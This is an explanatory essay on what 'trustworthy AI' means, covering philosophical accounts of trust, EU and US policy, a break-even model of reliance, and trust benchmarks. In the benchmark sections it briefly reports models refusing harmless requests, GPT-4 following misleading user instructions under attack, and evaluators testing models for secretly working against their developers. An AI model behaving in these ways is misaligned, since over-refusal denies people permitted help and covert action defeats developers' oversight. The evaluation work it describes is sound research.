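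Simion and Kelp could instead count only functions that involve representing things accurately. YouTube's recommender would then be untrustworthy, but so would AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for writing useful code, and ChatGPT, which Carter described in early 2023 as putting conversational fluency ahead of accuracy. Only a minority of AI systems could be trustworthy. Carter doubts that AlphaCode belongs in the same category as the recommender, but he sees nothing in their account that separates the two.

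One possible repair is to count only functions that serve the person who trusts the system. AlphaCode serves the programmer who uses it, while the recommender mainly serves a company that sells advertising. But trustworthiness would then depend on whose interests a system serves as well as on its function, which brings back something like the goodwill that Simion and Kelp wanted to do without.

New kinds of AI system, which appear often, present another difficulty. The first program of its kind has no history of success, so only its design function can generate obligations. If the design is bad, the original problem returns.

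### Trust as giving discretion

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, agrees that machines bear no moral responsibility but denies that trusting them requires it. For example, a doctor who once used her own experience to judge whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment might now rely largely on a program's colour-coded risk score. She has then given the program discretion, meaning authority over a question that no rule settles in advance. Nickel counts this as trust if she does it because she both predicts that the program will do its job and thinks that it should. If she uses the score only because she has no other good option, she does not trust the program.

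The moral obligation concerns the program, but it falls on the people who develop and deploy it. Nickel calls this trust mainly because doing so explains what they owe the doctor. By inviting her to hand over part of her professional judgement, they take on a duty to her in particular, beyond the duties that come with any new medical equipment. The distinction seems real, since a ladder manufacturer owes its customers a sound ladder but does not invite them to hand over their judgement. Still, a sceptic could call the arrangement delegation rather than trust and keep all the same duties.

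Nickel's account is useful in practice because it helps us ask, of a particular system, what exactly the doctor lets the program decide, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether she knows them, and whether its authority stops where it should. If hospital managers used a clinical program to rate their doctors without telling them, a doctor's trust in it would be unsound even if its medical advice were excellent. The limits also matter because doctors may defer to a program when their own judgement should have made them doubt it, or lose skills they no longer practise.

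### Trust as relying without monitoring

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019) defend an account of trust in AI that involves neither goodwill nor obligation. A doctor who begins using a diagnostic system checks its results and revises her opinion of it as she goes. After enough good results, she may become willing to rely on it without gathering more information about what it can do. Ferrario and colleagues call this simple trust. In the fullest form of trust, she also believes the system is trustworthy.

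Durán and Pozzi question whether relying on a system becomes trusting it when the user stops checking it, since people seem able to rely on things without constantly updating their beliefs about them. An overworked doctor might also stop checking a program she has a low opinion of. Nickel objects that under simple trust, a doctor whose trust proves unwise can blame only herself, although the developers may have encouraged that trust.

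Simple trust is well suited to measurement because researchers can observe how often someone checks a system. But it describes the doctor, and leaves open whether the system deserves to go unchecked. It is an incomplete reply to Ryan because it does not explain what would make a machine worthy of that trust.

### Trust in the people behind the system

The Estonian philosopher Margit Sutrop argues that what we call trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Ryan similarly argues that users of the auction site eBay trust the company to protect them from fraud but only rely on its algorithms to suggest products. Both treat trust as directed at people and institutions, which can make promises, apologize and be blamed.

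Doctors have usually never met the developers of the programs they use. Nickel does not think this rules out trust. Someone stuck at home in quarantine may come to trust whoever delivers her parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several. A more serious problem is that the quality of the developers doesn't guarantee the quality of the program. A patient who learns that the developers are honest and skilled still doesn't know whether to believe the program's assessment of her mole.

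Nickel suggests that doctors trust developers through the program, somewhat as a listener judges an unknown composer through the music. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves unclear whom or what the doctor trusts. They also point out that learning systems can behave in ways their engineers could not foresee, so the engineers may not be at fault when a user feels that their trust has been breached.

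Sutrop makes an empirical claim, that people who say they trust AI really mean that they trust its makers, and a normative claim, that only the makers can deserve trust. The empirical claim is doubtful, because a patient who has never thought about the makers can sincerely say that she trusts the program. The normative claim could be true even if she means what she says. Ryan's argument supports the normative claim and does not depend on the empirical one.

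### Defending the term "trustworthy AI"

Zanotti and colleagues think that comparing definitions of trust leads to a stalemate, because philosophers do not agree on which relationships a definition should cover. They ask instead what the term "trustworthy AI" is useful for, and answer that it combines reliability with ethical requirements that reliability leaves out. Some skin-cancer algorithms, for example, performed well in testing but significantly worse on dark skin. Others are so opaque that nobody can reconstruct how they reached a diagnosis, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a wrong one.

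They accept that trust in AI differs from trust in people, but argue that the two share a core. Both require reliability and something beyond it, and both arise when someone is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. The additional requirement might be goodwill for a person, while for a system it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

This shared core is rather thin. Both kinds require "something beyond reliability", but this is a weak similarity if the something is entirely different in each case. People are also vulnerable when they merely rely on things, such as an old ladder. Zanotti and colleagues show that regulators need a term for systems that are both reliable and ethically acceptable, but not that the term has to be "trustworthy". They mention in passing that one could treat the word as a metaphor.

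The term is also too broad to give an engineer much help in choosing between privacy and transparency. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 AI ethics guidelines and found that they linked trustworthiness to almost everything their writers considered good, with little discussion of what to do when these goods conflict.

However, giving up the word also has a drawback. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) observes that if people can trust only agents, they cannot distrust anything else either. Ryan could reply that they may still call a system unreliable, but that would not fit YouTube's recommender, which very reliably keeps people watching. Its critics could call it harmful or manipulative, but "untrustworthy" seems a natural word for something that does its job well against its users' interests.

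### What makes a system worth relying on

Both sides agree that a system nobody should rely on does not deserve trust. Durán and Pozzi compare two ways of justifying reliance. One is transparency, or understanding how a system produces its outputs. The other is computational reliabilism, which Durán developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. On this approach, people can justify relying on an opaque system by finding indicators that it is reliable.

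Transparency can be partial. For example, one method measures how strongly each input influences an output. Researchers applied it to a program that had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The main influences on the result were his marital status, relationship and education, although one might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin.

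But a tool that explains an algorithm may itself be biased or mistaken, and checking it with a second tool raises the same doubt about the second, and so on. Durán and Pozzi conclude that people must either keep going until they reach a tool they can check themselves, which may be impractical, or accept some tool on faith. This is a good objection to relying on explanations alone, but it is weaker if researchers can test the tool on simple algorithms whose workings they already know.

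A correct explanation of an AI system's output may also fail to show that the output is right. Knowing that a program called a mole a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 millimetres does not show that the mole was a melanoma. Reinhardt points out that more transparency reduces uncertainty and therefore the need for trust.

Computational reliabilism defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not. Indicators of reliability fall into three groups: technical performance, including how developers tested the system and handled its data; the scientific knowledge and methods built into it; and the debates through which experts and others come to accept or reject its results. One such debate concerned baricitinib, an existing drug that the drug-discovery system BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for the effects of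 COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The debate improved the grounds for using the result, although the system's internal workings remained opaque.

Being right "more often than not" is far too low a standard for medicine, since a program that was right 51% of the time would meet it. Even under a much higher standard, a generally reliable program may tell a patient with cancer that she is healthy, and it is unclear whether her doctor should keep relying on it. Researchers also rarely have every relevant indicator of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few they have, a problem Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few".

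The two approaches detect different faults, so a hospital should want both kinds of evidence. Suppose that clinics photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, and the mole program learns to look for rulers. It could do very well in tests on photographs from the same clinics, but an analysis of its inputs would reveal the problem. Another program might examine all the right features but weigh them badly, which only testing would show.

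### What the dispute changes for governance

Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers are still debating reliance and trust in AI. Regulators can do a good deal without waiting for an answer. Applied to the mole program, the various accounts would require quite specific investigations:

| Account | What investigators would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Which features of a photograph determine the result, and whether the explanation is accurate |
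| Computational reliabilism | How the developers tested the program, what medical knowledge it uses, and whether its results survived expert criticism |
| Obligations from function | What useful work explains the continued existence of such programs, and how consistently this one does it |
| Discretion | Which question doctors let it answer, whether they have good reasons, and where its authority ends |
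| Relying without monitoring | Whether its record justifies doctors in no longer checking it |
| Trust only in people | Whether the manufacturer is competent and honest, and answers for errors |
| Reliability plus ethical requirements | Whether it is accurate for all skin colours, reasonably transparent and subject to human oversight |

Most of these investigations would be worthwhile whichever account is right. Ryan and Zanotti disagree about the word "trustworthy", but neither would want a clinic to use a program that misses melanomas on dark skin.

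The dispute matters more for what regulators certify. If only people and organisations can deserve trust, a certificate should describe the mole program as accurate, safe or fair, and a separate investigation should establish whether the manufacturer is trustworthy. On Simion and Kelp's account, a regulator could call the program itself trustworthy, but only for particular tasks and to a particular degree.

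The definition of trust also matters for human oversight. If a rule makes doctors check every output, they cannot trust the program in Ferrario and colleagues' sense, but they can still trust it in Nickel's sense if they leave some question to it. A policy that requires both oversight and trust should therefore specify which kind of trust it requires.

Responsibility is the most contentious issue. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy will shift blame from companies to machines. Nickel thinks the opposite can happen, because developers who invite trust take on obligations. Only empirical research can show which effect is more common. Either way, legislators can make manufacturers liable without using the word "trust".

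The harder question is whether manufacturers should answer for behaviour they could not foresee. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over learning machines to be responsible for everything they do. Ryan replies that a carmaker cannot deny responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in the car's decision-making, and that it would be good if liability made companies more cautious. His reply is persuasive for products that companies choose to sell, but it depends on what companies owe their customers, not on whether anyone can trust a machine.

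Surveys and experiments also remain useful despite the dispute. If Ryan is right, a patient who says she trusts the mole program has a misplaced attitude. But that attitude may still lead her to skip her appointment, so a hospital has reason to find out how many patients share it.

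## Laws and policy documents that expect trustworthy AI to be trusted

Governments have adopted "trustworthy AI" as a policy goal partly because they want people to use AI. A law on programs like the mole program could protect patients from a bad one, but it could also encourage them to use a good one. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, describe the reasoning behind this second aim, which has four steps:

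1. Laws and standards make AI systems trustworthy.
2. People notice this and trust the systems.
3. Because they trust the systems, they use them more.
4. Wider use brings economic and social benefits.

Step 1 depends on the normative question. Steps 2 and 3 are predictions about people that surveys, experiments or records of use could disprove. Step 4 depends on how good the systems are and how people use them.

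Laux and colleagues see some basis for the strategy. Nobody can order people to trust something, so offering signs of trustworthiness is probably the best regulators can do. But it can fail. Britain once required annual reports to Parliament on laboratory animal use, hoping openness would make research more trustworthy. The reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. People who have suffered discrimination may also have good reason to doubt credentials that others accept.

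### The European documents

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, predicted that an ethical approach would make users trust AI and so lead to wider use. The final guidelines of April 2019 made the more careful claim that people might be slower to adopt AI, and society might miss its benefits, unless the systems and the people behind them were demonstrably worthy of trust.

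The draft treats trustworthiness as enough to produce trust, while the final text treats it only as something trust requires. Under the final text, an AI system could be trustworthy and still not be trusted, just as patients may avoid a licensed doctor.

The group also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines have never had legal force.

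In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission called trustworthiness a prerequisite for the use of AI in Europe and described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". It added that a future law should give citizens the confidence to use AI. Here the Commission returned to the draft's more optimistic prediction, since a law could remove one obstacle to trust without making anyone confident.

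The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Under *Article 1*, one purpose of the Act is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 links trustworthiness directly to use, and *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) accordingly finds no explicit policy goal about human trust in the Act.

People sometimes have to use systems they distrust, so a rise in use could satisfy part of Article 1 without showing that step 2 or 3 had happened.

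Most of the Act's demands on risky systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and keeping the original date risked much higher costs.

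The mole program would probably belong to the second group. If its manufacturer sells the first copy to a private clinic before the new date, it can keep selling copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Until those requirements apply to the program, patients cannot assume that it meets them just because it is on sale, although it must still comply with the law on medical devices.

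The amendment also weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The legislators did not change the Act's purpose, stated in Article 1.

### The American documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. NIST expects that managing the risks of AI will make systems more trustworthy and that this will build public trust, which amounts to steps 1 and 2. The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI resemble the European list and include safety, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias.

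In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This revision would change the official account of AI's risks without changing any AI system, and there is little reason to expect it to affect the public's trust in AI.

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, refers in its title to the empirical question of whether people will trust AI. It replaced a 2024 memorandum whose title ended with "Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence". The title changed more than the content, because the section on public trust consists largely of rules for managing risk. Agencies must, for example, test high-impact systems before using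 them, monitor them afterwards, give people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had a year to put these practices in place.

These rules could make a system for deciding benefits much better without any applicant hearing about them. The memorandum also differs from the usual reasoning because it refers to the public's trust, although officials are the ones who use the systems. Public trust can affect officials' use of AI only indirectly, for instance if voters who distrust a system press their representatives to stop it.

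### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the AI Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They examined the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned systems with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk systems if the risks that remained after precautions were acceptable. Before sale, high-risk systems also had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The adopted Act keeps this structure.

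Their first objection is that the developers of many high-risk systems assess themselves, and so decide what is acceptable. A company that sells software for screening job applicants would judge how many qualified people the software may wrongly reject, although it has a financial interest in the answer. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve independent assessment bodies. These bodies charge developers a fee, and developers seem free to choose among them, so a lenient body may attract more business.

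Laux and colleagues also object that nobody can establish trustworthiness once and for all before a system goes on sale. They consider it the result of continuing controls, communication and accountability. The Act instead draws a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and legislators have already had to move it. The 2026 amendment banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, a risk that victims presumably found unacceptable before the ban.

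Experts and the public may also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Studies of other technologies have found that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but it is unclear whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. If trust in institutions makes risks seem acceptable, the AI Act can make people trust AI only if they already trust the Act. If people trust whatever they already find acceptable, their general attitude to AI and their experience of it will matter more than an expert's assessment.

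These objections apply more to the label "trustworthy" than to the rule. Any law that allows some risky products and forbids others has to draw a line. A driving test also has a pass mark, but passing it doesn't mean that someone should drive a school minibus. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so the first assessment is not final. Legislators could keep all these requirements and call the systems that meet them "compliant" instead.

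*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) reads the Act more favourably, as an infrastructure of trust that supplies proxies for trustworthiness. These are signs people can rely on when they cannot examine a system themselves. One is the CE mark, which shows that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. On this reading, a patient who trusts a program because of its CE mark is relying on the authorities who oversee the marking.

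This is a reasonable way for a patient to decide, provided that the mark distinguishes good programs from bad ones. But *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* argues that these proxies are unlikely to be adequate when companies test systems in real-world conditions. The 2026 amendment extended the scope for such tests to AI in medical devices and other regulated products, so more people may encounter systems for which these proxies are not enough.

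### What the research on public services supports

To find out whether the Act could produce well-placed trust, Laux and colleagues carried out a narrative literature review, selecting studies systematically and discussing their common themes without combining the results statistically. In April 2022 they searched two databases for research on trust and AI in the public sector. They kept 71 of the 541 papers they found, classing 38 as mainly normative and 33 as mainly empirical. They then discussed 13 normative and nine empirical papers that dealt with citizens' trust, involved institutions, and treated trust as an outcome to be explained.

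The normative papers generally favoured public accountability and a role for ordinary citizens, whereas the Act leaves most judgements to experts. The papers' recommendations included explaining decisions, giving people a right to challenge them, and obtaining informed consent. None of the nine empirical papers examined consent, and the evidence on transparency was mixed. Keeping a human involved in decisions had the most empirical support of the recommendations.

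That finding also shows how trust in a system can rise without the system becoming more trustworthy. A company could raise trust by assuring people that a human reviews every decision, even if the reviewer has no time to change any of them. Laux and colleagues therefore warn that companies could manipulate people's trust.

Trust also varied by service. In a Japanese study by Naomi Aoki, people had less initial trust in government chatbots for questions about parental support than for those about sorting waste. The proposed Act counted neither service as high-risk. A general law cannot easily reflect such differences, so there is good reason to doubt that it will raise trust everywhere.

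The review supports Laux and colleagues' conclusion that the Act's effect on trust is uncertain, but it cannot show that the Act will fail to produce trust. None of the nine empirical studies had participants from the EU, and the review covered only public services, where people often cannot refuse to use a system. A patient choosing a mole program for herself may respond differently. Some of the papers that Laux and colleagues classed as empirical proposed a model of trust without testing it. They also analysed the proposed Act, which lacked some rights that the adopted Act gives people, including a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

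### When more reliance does good

Even if steps 1 to 3 all work and the law leads more people to rely on AI, whether society benefits depends on how often the systems are right and how much harm their mistakes do. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a program is right with probability p. A person who relies on it gains b when it is right and loses h when it is wrong, while a person who ignores it neither gains nor loses. The average gain for someone who relies on it is pb − (1 − p)h. If a share t of the population relies on it, the average net benefit across the whole population is:

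t(pb − (1 − p)h)

Raising t increases this benefit only if the part in brackets is positive, so pb must be greater than (1 − p)h. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

p > h/(b + h)

If a mistake does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, then b = 1 and h = 4, and the break-even point is 4/5, or 0.8. The table shows the total result for 1,000 people.

| Share who rely on the program | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
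|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 − 600 = −250 | 450 − 200 = +250 |
| 80% | 560 − 960 = −400 | 720 − 320 = +400 |

A successful campaign to increase trust in the worse program would increase the total harm from 250 to 400. The same campaign for the better program would increase the total benefit by 150.

An average can also hide that more trust would harm some people. If the mole program were right 70% of the time for the tenth of patients who have dark skin and 92% of the time for everyone else, it would be right about 90% of the time overall, but patients with dark skin would still be better off ignoring it.

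The break-even point changes if people can recognise mistakes. Suppose doctors using the worse program notice and ignore half of its wrong answers, without rejecting any correct ones. The average gain becomes 0.7 − 0.15 × 4, or +0.1, so the program does slightly more good than harm. This is one reason weakening the duty to train staff could matter.

Patients who ignore the program may ask a doctor instead, who can also be wrong. If the doctor is right with probability q, and the gains and losses are the same, moving one patient from the doctor to the program changes the expected result by (p − q)(b + h). This helps whenever the program is right more often than the doctor. Even the program that is right 70% of the time would improve on a doctor who is right 60% of the time, although patients would be better off still using neither.

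### Trust as a resource

Some governments describe public trust as an economic asset. In 2017 the Nordic Council of Ministers called it "a type of gold" for the Nordic countries. In its 2020 AI strategy, Norway hoped that trustworthy AI would give it an advantage in global competition. A Belgian coalition wrote in 2019 that without public trust, innovation was "off the table".

Critics argue that such language turns trust into a commodity. AI companies need many willing users, partly because those users supply data, and governments want the resulting economic growth. On this view, both come to treat trust as a resource and sceptical citizens as an obstacle. The critics mainly worry that officials will ask how to increase trust and forget to ask whether the systems deserve it.

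The quotations show how governments justify their policies, which may differ from how they regulate. A government can also have a self-interested reason for adopting good policies. Germany's 2018 strategy, for example, included the hope that Europe's strict data protection would build trust and so help European companies, which gives Germany a reason to keep data protection strict.

The criticism is most convincing where publicity is cheaper than improving the AI system. An advertising campaign raises t, while better testing and design raise p. A government that values trust only for the growth it brings may be tempted to choose the campaign, even though the campaign does harm if the program is below the break-even point.

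Defenders of these policies can reply that leaving good systems unused also harms people. If reliance on the better program fell from 80% to 50%, the 1,000 people in the example would lose 150 units of benefit, partly because doctors would catch some melanomas later. Laux and colleagues accept that refusing to trust something trustworthy can be imprudent and, in rare cases, unjust. They add that people who lose trust in a public institution may support it and comply with it less, which makes it work worse.

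This reply is right that undertrust is harmful, but that does not justify trying to raise trust in AI generally. Officials first have to know which systems are above the break-even point, and for whom. They also have to check that distrust is why people avoid these systems, since a survey of Americans by Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict support for developing it.

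### From trustworthy companies to trustworthy systems

Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, objects to the policies for a different reason. She traces how lawyers and policymakers have used the word "trust" in regulating digital technology. Privacy scholars wanted companies that hold personal data to owe their users duties of loyalty, like those of a doctor or lawyer. Until recently, online platforms largely governed themselves through "Trust & Safety" teams, which moderated content. Both uses of the word concerned whether people could trust an organisation. With "trustworthy AI", policymakers began asking whether people could trust the system itself.

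Ryan had already warned that this shifts responsibility away from companies. Angel thinks it also hides their power and the public's vulnerability to it. Auditors can measure how often a system fails, but not whether its maker dominates a market, manipulates citizens or weakens democracy by doing so. A manufacturer might sell an excellent mole program, drive every competitor out of business and then raise its prices. Patients would then have more reason to distrust the manufacturer, even though the program was as accurate as before.

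Her description fits the label better than it fits the AI Act, which places its duties on the companies and public bodies that provide or use AI. Providers of high-risk systems, for example, must have procedures for managing quality. The European guidelines also mentioned the people behind the systems. But most of the European requirements and NIST's characteristics concern how a system works and how people manage it, so an organisation could satisfy nearly all of them while abusing its market power.

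Angel agrees with critics who said that talk of trust in privacy law made corporate power look legitimate, so she does not want simply to return to the older approach. She would direct attention to the whole system of companies, incentives and institutions that produces AI. This would reveal more of the relevant harms but would be much harder to turn into requirements that an inspector could check, and she acknowledges that technical definitions are better in this respect.

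People who agree on the term "trustworthy AI" may therefore want quite different things. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, explain the lack of an agreed definition by distinguishing four worldviews, which emerged from discussions among heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University:

- In the technocratic view, trust is a matter of measurement.
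- In the relational view, it depends on agency and a social contract.
- In the critical view, the main issue is power.
- In the pragmatic view, trust comes from everyday checking.

People who hold these views might ask how often the mole program errs, how patients and doctors deal with it, what power its manufacturer has over them, and whether a doctor can easily check its answers. NIST's framework mostly reflects the first view, and Angel's argument belongs to the third.

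Broniatowski and colleagues call trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different groups can use together while understanding it differently. This may help explain why the term "trustworthy AI" has succeeded politically, since industry, regulators and campaigners can all support it without agreeing on what it is. The four views come from discussions at one university, which cannot show how common each view is or rule out others.

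They recommend including all four views and acknowledging where they contradict each other. That is sensible for a research programme, but a regulator sometimes has to choose between them. If the mole program is accurate and its manufacturer is abusing a monopoly, the technocratic view supports approving the program and the critical view supports acting against the manufacturer. The regulator could do both under different laws, but patients would not learn about the monopoly abuse from hearing the program called "trustworthy".

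## Tests and audits of whether a system deserves trust

A regulator cannot call the mole program accurate or fair until somebody has measured its performance. To make the normative question measurable, investigators choose the properties that matter, tests for them, and a threshold that a system has to reach. For the mole program, they might choose the ability to find melanomas on every colour of skin, test the program on photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and require it to find 95% of the melanomas.

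Tests can measure how well a system performs, but not how well it must perform to deserve trust. Suppose a program rates how suspicious each mole looks, and its manufacturer must choose the rating at which it refers a patient to a doctor. With a low cut-off, to use invented numbers, the program misses 2 of every 100 melanomas and refers 300 of every 1,000 healthy patients. Raising the cut-off reduces those referrals to 50 but increases the missed melanomas to 8. More testing would make these numbers more precise, but it would not show how many needless appointments are worth accepting to find one more melanoma. A regulator could require the program to do at least as well as the average dermatologist, but this assumes that the average dermatologist is good enough, and a patient with no dermatologist nearby might reasonably accept a less accurate program.

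Choosing which properties to test is also a value judgement. If nobody thinks performance on dark skin matters enough to measure separately, a program that fails on dark skin can pass every test. Choosing the tests is more technical, but testers can still get it wrong, for example if their photographs let the program pass by recognising rulers.

### The hallucination rate

Researchers say that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used measure of hallucination, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced as part of a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The version of the test in use in late 2026 has 3,000 questions. Each model answers them once, without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence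 Benchmarking*.

The firm wanted to discourage guessing. Most tests give credit for correct answers and no penalty for wrong ones, which, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, rewards models for attempting every question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore the share of questions on which a model guessed, counting only those it could not answer correctly.

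The leading models differ widely on this measure. Developers let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Argon, also at high effort, has a rate of 4%.

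Argon is not the most accurate of these models. It answered only about 48% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all the models tested. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% but would be useless. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the firm's list.

The rate also does not show how often a user will receive a false answer. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first answers 80 correctly and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. The second answers 40 correctly and declines 50, so its rate is 10/60, or about 17%. Both give users the same number of false answers, but the model that answers more questions correctly has a rate three times as high.

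For this reason Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows results per 100 questions for four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy. The wrong-answer counts and the correct-answer count for Opus 5.5 were calculated from the published scores. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

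| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Score if a wrong answer counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | −3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 40 |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score, although it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. But the net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, which may be fair when little depends on the answers. If a mistake does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, as in the earlier break-even example, both Gemini models overtake Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 does slightly more harm than good. Someone asking about drug doses should probably look at the last column, but she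 could not learn that from the test results.

The rate also depends on the effort setting. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A score therefore describes a model at one setting, and people who use the model inside somebody else's product may not know which setting it uses.

Chance is a smaller worry, because with 3,000 questions, random variation shifts these models' accuracy by only about two percentage points either way, too little to explain the large gaps. The models also don't seem to have memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and when it compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions, the average scores differed by 0.2 points.

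### Adding up many measures

A system can be truthful and still leak private data or treat people unfairly, so researchers have built benchmarks that cover many properties. *DecodingTrust* (Boxin Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse when users tried to make it misbehave, apparently because it followed their misleading instructions more precisely.

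*TrustLLM* (2024), by Lichao Sun, Yue Huang and colleagues, compared 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests, which can make a model look safer while making it less useful. The researchers also listed transparency and accountability among the principles of trustworthy AI but left both out of the benchmark, which tests models by prompting them and so can't show whether a company answers for its mistakes.

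Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they covered. Fixed questions also become less useful over time, because they can end up in the training data for new models. A 2025 successor, *TrustGen* by Yue Huang and colleagues, therefore generates new test cases. It also extends the approach to models that produce or interpret images. The drawback is that models tested at different times may get different questions.

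An overall score hides trade-offs like the one *DecodingTrust* found, in which GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but worse under attack. If the gain and the loss were equal, the two models would have the same average. That average would not help a company choose between them, even though it might prefer GPT-4 for in-house use by its staff and GPT-3.5 for a public chatbot.

The weight given to each measure can also change which system ranks higher. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, shows this, though it measures ability more than trustworthiness. Accuracy on its factual test counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. With those weights, Gemini 4 Argon earns about 9.6 points from the test and Claude Opus 5.5 about 9.0. If accuracy counted for the full 15%, the same answers would earn Opus 5.5 9.8 points and Argon 7.2,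 reversing their order.

Either set of weights is defensible, and a buyer comparing dozens of models needs some way to shorten the list. But an average lets excellent privacy make up for missed melanomas, so a hospital choosing one system should look at the separate scores and reject any system that fails badly on something essential, however well it does on everything else.

### Looking inside the developers

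Testing a finished model also comes too late to catch some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, often long before release. Risks also depend on procedures that tests of a finished model don't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research stands to gain from wider access because it tests models for the tendency to work secretly against their developers.

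Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to test. In 2025 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. In autumn 2026 both companies went further and began to let assessors work inside the organisation. This goes some way towards the outside audits that Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020.

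Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a team of six METR researchers employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

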